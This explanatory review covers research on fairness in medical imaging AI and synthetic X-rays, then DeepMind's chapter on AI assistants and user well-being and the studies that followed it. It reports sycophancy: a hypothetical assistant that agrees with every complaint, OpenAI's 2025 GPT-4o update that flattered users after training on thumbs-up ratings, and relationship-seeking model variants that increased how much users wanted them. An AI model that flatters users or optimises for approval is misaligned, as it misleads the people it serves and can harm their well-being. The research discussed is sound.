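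### Whether fairness carries over to new hospitals

Less than three months later, the same journal published *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), a broader test of whether models remain fair under distribution shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They compared ordinary training with several established methods for improving fairness, such as giving more weight to under-represented groups or removing demographic information from a model's features.

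Some of these remedies closed the fairness gaps on the Boston images with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, across 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and an attribute. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

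In one of their examples, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues did not test synthetic images, and the 2024 study by Ktena and her colleagues measured fairness on data from elsewhere, so the two don't conflict. But the comparison shows how limited the X-ray evidence for synthetic images was. It covered one outside dataset and one attribute, sex, because the NIH images have no race labels.

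The studies also measured fairness differently. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital has to pick a score above which it acts. Two groups can have the same AUC but different rates of missed disease at that score. Yang and colleagues compared those rates, which are closer to what patients experience.

For developers choosing between models, their most useful finding is that models whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics tended to be fairer at new hospitals than those with the smallest fairness gap at the original one. This fits the idea that synthetic images help by weakening misleading cues, although Ktena and her colleagues measured differences between regions rather than how much the features revealed about sex or age.

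### Later tests of synthetic X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) ran a wider test in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They built a generator that takes a patient's age, sex and race or ethnicity along with a description of the X-ray, and used it to make 565,000 images. Adding these to 66,000 real images from Boston made no difference to performance there (an AUC of 0.770, against 0.772 without them). It raised AUC by 4% to 5% on three of four outside datasets and had no effect on the fourth. A classifier trained only on synthetic images also beat the one trained on real images on the same three. These findings are good support for the 2024 X-ray result because they come from a different team using a different generator.

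Training first on synthetic X-rays and then on real ones raised AUC by an average of 6.5% across the five datasets, compared with 2.7% for training on a mix of the two.

Moroianu and colleagues also looked at combinations of attributes, such as Black women or men aged 40 to 60. With synthetic pretraining, the gap between these groups in how often the classifier wrongly cleared sick patients shrank by 19.3% on average. The AUC gap fell on most of the outside data, but it rose from 0.295 to 0.315 on a Spanish dataset, and the gap between groups defined by sex and race in Boston did not change.

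The generator performed worse for Asian patients, the rarest group in the real training data. After the researchers discarded images that didn't match the requested demographics, they had about 98,000 images of Asian patients and about 156,000 of each of the other three groups. Ktena and her colleagues had warned that a generator can make up for scarce data only to the extent that it has learned from the few examples available.

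In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger improvements. As they increased the synthetic share of the training data from 0% to 100%, one model's gap between the sexes fell from 0.030 to 0.003 and its gap between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010.

These results deserve less weight than the 2025 ones. The models trained on real or mixed data were tested on held-out parts of the same datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do at a new hospital. The main fairness table also compares two models trained with synthetic images against five others with different designs, so the effect of the images can't be separated from that of the design. Nor were the synthetic-trained models fairer on every measure. One of the other five had a slightly smaller age gap than either of them, and another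 matched the smallest gap between the sexes. Rehman and colleagues add to the evidence that synthetic X-rays can be useful for training, but say little about whether fairness transfers.

### Memorised patients

A generator can also reproduce its training images, which in medicine may expose a patient's scan. The risk is probably greatest for the people the method is meant to help, because a model with only a few examples of a rare disease in a small group has little else to learn from. The 2024 paper lists memorisation of rare cases as an unsolved problem and does not claim that its synthetic images are anonymous.

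Ktena had already co-authored a paper on a possible remedy. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to image generators. This technique limits how much any one training image can affect the model by capping each image's influence during training and adding random noise to every update.

The team tried it on the same lymph node dataset. A classifier trained only on the private synthetic images was 91.1% accurate at a new hospital. That was slightly better than the 90.5% they got by training a private classifier directly on real images, but below the 96.5% of the best model without privacy protection.

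The protection was fairly loose. Under differential privacy with parameter ε, adding or removing one image can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a very small probability of exceeding that limit. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used an ε of 10, which is common in this field but allows a factor of about 22,000. Their images were also only 32 pixels square. The X-rays in the 2024 study had 49 times as many pixels, and private training becomes harder as images get larger. In 2025, Moroianu and colleagues still called for more research on preventing generators from revealing patients' identities.

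## Well-being in DeepMind's report on AI assistants

Ktena co-wrote a chapter on how to check whether an AI assistant is good for the person using it, which is much harder than checking a diagnostic model against a doctor's diagnosis. The chapter is part of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report of more than 200 pages that Google DeepMind published in April 2024. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling led its 57 authors. They define an AI assistant as an agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. In their view, aligning an assistant with human values involves the assistant, the user, the developer and society, so an assistant can go wrong by favouring one of these parties too much, for instance by restricting users unduly for the sake of national security.

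Nenad Tomašev, Ktena and six colleagues wrote the sixth chapter, on well-being. They wanted to explain how developers could build assistants that serve users' well-being, which first requires some idea of what well-being is.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers distinguish what is good in itself from what is good only as a means to something else, as money usually is. Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues compare three kinds of theory about what is good in itself for a person.

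Hedonism equates well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a friendship or a university degree is good for someone only because it brings them pleasure or spares them pain. Critics reply that an achievement can be worth more than the enjoyment it brings, and that hedonism counts malicious pleasures the same as any others. It is also unclear how to compare one person's pleasure with another's, but this is more a problem for policymakers who want to apply the theory than a reason to think it false.

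Desire theories equate well-being with getting what one wants, but their supporters disagree about which wants count. Some count revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, and others count ideal preferences, which the person would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Desire theories let each person decide what makes their life go well, but they don't easily explain why people often benefit from things they had never thought to want.

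According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them. Someone has to decide what belongs on the list and whether to overrule a person who doesn't care about those things.

Suppose a man has argued with his brother and can't sleep. From midnight until two he complains to an assistant trained on users' ratings. The assistant agrees with him every time, and he gives every answer a thumbs-up.

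A hedonist would weigh the two hours of comfort against the next day's tiredness and whatever the man loses if the quarrel drags on. The ratings cover only the comfort. For a desire theorist, the man's behaviour reveals a preference for talking until two, but with a clear head he might have preferred to sleep and phone his brother in the morning. He might still have chosen to talk if he knows that he needs to vent before he can make peace. On an objective-list theory that includes health and close relationships, the conversation was probably bad for him even if he never regrets it. A developer who accepted that view might have the assistant suggest going to bed at midnight, but would then have to justify interfering with what the man had asked for.

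### Measuring something nobody can observe

Researchers cannot measure pleasure directly, let alone the satisfaction of ideal preferences, so they rely on proxies. Some ask people how happy or satisfied they are, while others record outward conditions such as income and education. Groups are hard to compare with either approach, because people from different cultures may interpret the same question differently, and money matters more to some groups than to others.

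A good proxy has high construct validity, meaning that it relates closely to what it stands for. Proxies that are easier to measure are often less valid. Income, for example, is easy to record but frequently doesn't translate into satisfaction with life. Even health can be a weak proxy, and Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues cite a study of people near the end of life in which current illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being.

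The choice of proxy also depends on what one thinks matters. The U-index, for example, measures how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. The midnight conversation might lower the man's U-index without improving his relationship with his brother.

Most existing measures also rest on correlations. Even if people who sleep well are happier, an assistant that reminds users to go to bed may not make them happier. The chapter therefore calls for experiments that test whether an intervention works.

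### Preferences that the assistant helps to form

The chapter's main precedent is recommender systems. These tend to optimise for short-term reward, partly because they need quick signals from users, and the long-term value of a recommendation takes longer to appear. Short-term and long-term goals don't always conflict, but achieving one doesn't guarantee achieving the other. An assistant that learns from behaviour faces the same difficulty because it has access only to users' revealed preferences, not their ideal ones, and its developer may have a commercial reason to settle for the revealed ones. The assistant can partly address this by offering several plans that balance the user's goals differently and letting the user choose.

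The harder problem is that an assistant may change what its user wants. If the man spends every night for a year this way, he may come to prefer it even on calm reflection. His approval is then partly a product of the assistant, so it is no longer an independent check on the assistant's value. Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues warn that it may become hard to distinguish users whose lives have improved from users who have merely adapted. They cite a 2008 experiment by Smith and Kantor in which people using deliberately worsened versions of a search engine succeeded as often as people using the normal one, because they had learned to work around the faults. The success rate alone would not have shown that the search engine had been made worse.

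### The recommendations and their limits

The chapter ends with six recommendations for developers:

1. Involve experts in psychology, health and social science, and people from different cultural and demographic groups, in the design.
2. Be open about which idea of well-being the design relies on, and don't impose a single idea on everyone.
3. Choose proxies on the basis of research, rather than assuming that greater efficiency makes people better off.
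4. Distinguish short-term preferences from long-term ones, and revealed preferences from ideal ones.
5. Collect the data needed to understand users' well-being, and protect their privacy while doing so.
6. Monitor the effects after release, with measures that experts choose together with the technical team.

Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues believe that assistants should not harm users' well-being. They take no position on whether assistants should also improve it. They also don't choose between the three theories, so a developer could follow all six recommendations and still not know whether the assistant should tell the man to go to bed.

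The chapter names commercial incentives as a danger, but none of its recommendations addresses how a company makes money or calls for an outside audit. That omission matters more because 52 of the report's 57 authors list a Google unit as an affiliation, and Google sells AI assistants. Gabriel and colleagues sought feedback from outside experts, and they concede that a report written mainly by specialists is likely to have blind spots, which experiments and involving other affected people could help correct. However, they do not list their employer among the report's limitations.

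They describe their method as speculative, and defend it by arguing that if society waits until the effects of a technology are certain, it will probably be too late to change course. They accept that they will have missed some risks, and that many of their empirical claims are conjectures. In 2024 they had few studies of fluent, general-purpose assistants to draw on, though there are now more.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

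On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, much like the assistant in the midnight example.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

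Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reaction. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such problems, even when user tests look good.

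The episode supports the chapter's warning about using approval as a proxy. The warning is less impressive as a prediction, because researchers already knew that models trained on human ratings could become sycophantic, and the chapter cites earlier work on the problem. OpenAI's account also doesn't show how a few days of flattery affected anyone's well-being, and researchers would need to follow users over time to find out.

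### Trials with users

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each of the nine groups combined one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked). Participants received $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

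After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on it than those who could talk about anything. Whether personal conversations were better or worse for them depends on which proxy for well-being is used. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

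A smaller trial did have such a group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

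The best test of the chapter's ideas is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The team used one to make five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

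After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they finished the month about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They didn't find these versions more helpful, and there was no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

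Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the relationship-seeking versions caused one extra case of this for every 23 people who used them instead of the colder ones.

These results support two of the chapter's conjectures. Ratings from a single conversation overstated how much people would like a warm assistant later, and a month of use changed what they wanted. The trial is weaker evidence of harm. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But compared with people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. That comparison wasn't randomised, so it only hints that the emotional conversations failed to improve people's emotional health rather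 than damaging it.

Findings from four weeks of short, paid conversations may also not generalize to people who have chosen an AI companion and used it for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. At follow-up, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The associations were small, and the team measured all three in the same survey, so isolation may have led people to the chatbots rather than the reverse.

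Still, it makes sense to look for effects on time spent with other people, because Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues had suggested that much of the benefit of assistants might come from helping users strengthen their bonds with others.

All of these studies are about conversation, but the 2024 report defines an assistant by its ability to plan and act for a user. The trials don't show what happens to people who hand over their planning or correspondence to an assistant.

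### Benchmarks for well-being

Because trials are slow and developers release models often, several teams have built benchmarks that test the model without waiting for effects on people. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced one with 1,229 questions across seven dimensions, including character, close relationships and happiness. AI models acting as expert judges score the open-ended answers. The benchmark resembles an objective list whose items were chosen by its designers.

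In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) went further by simulating whole conversations. They tested ten leading models on 809 measures, using 48,540 conversations between a model and a simulated teenager or adult. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Human experts reviewed a sample, and in 83.3% of cases most of them agreed with the AI judge.

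The scenarios put pressure on the model to misbehave, so the 53.1% doesn't mean that chatbots harm people in almost half of ordinary conversations. It does suggest that, under pressure, models often fail to meet the chapter's minimum requirement of avoiding harm. But the benchmark only measures how models behave towards imaginary users. It doesn't test whether that behaviour affects real people's well-being, which is the causal question that the chapter wanted experiments to answer.

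### Company policies

AI companies have been less cautious than the chapter about whether assistants should improve people's lives. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the aim is to help users thrive. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also tracks whether they come back, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a reason to distrust that measure, since people can want more of an AI that has done nothing for their health.

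OpenAI has also brought in outside expertise, in line with the chapter's first recommendation. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standards. The figure doesn't measure how users fared. The same month, OpenAI set up an advisory council, which its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes as helping to define healthy interactions with AI.

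OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, and that another 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, which would make each group about 1.35 million people. In the same post, the company announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a feature that lets adults name someone to alert if they may need support. It also noted that a court had grouped several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California.

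Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted something close to the chapter's ideal preferences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind users "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

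That differs from an objective list. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues consider it harmful to complete a student's task without teaching anything, whereas Askell and colleagues would first consider whether the person wants to learn. The second approach respects people's choices more, but it is harder to apply because Claude has to infer from a conversation what someone would want on reflection, and the person may never have thought about it.
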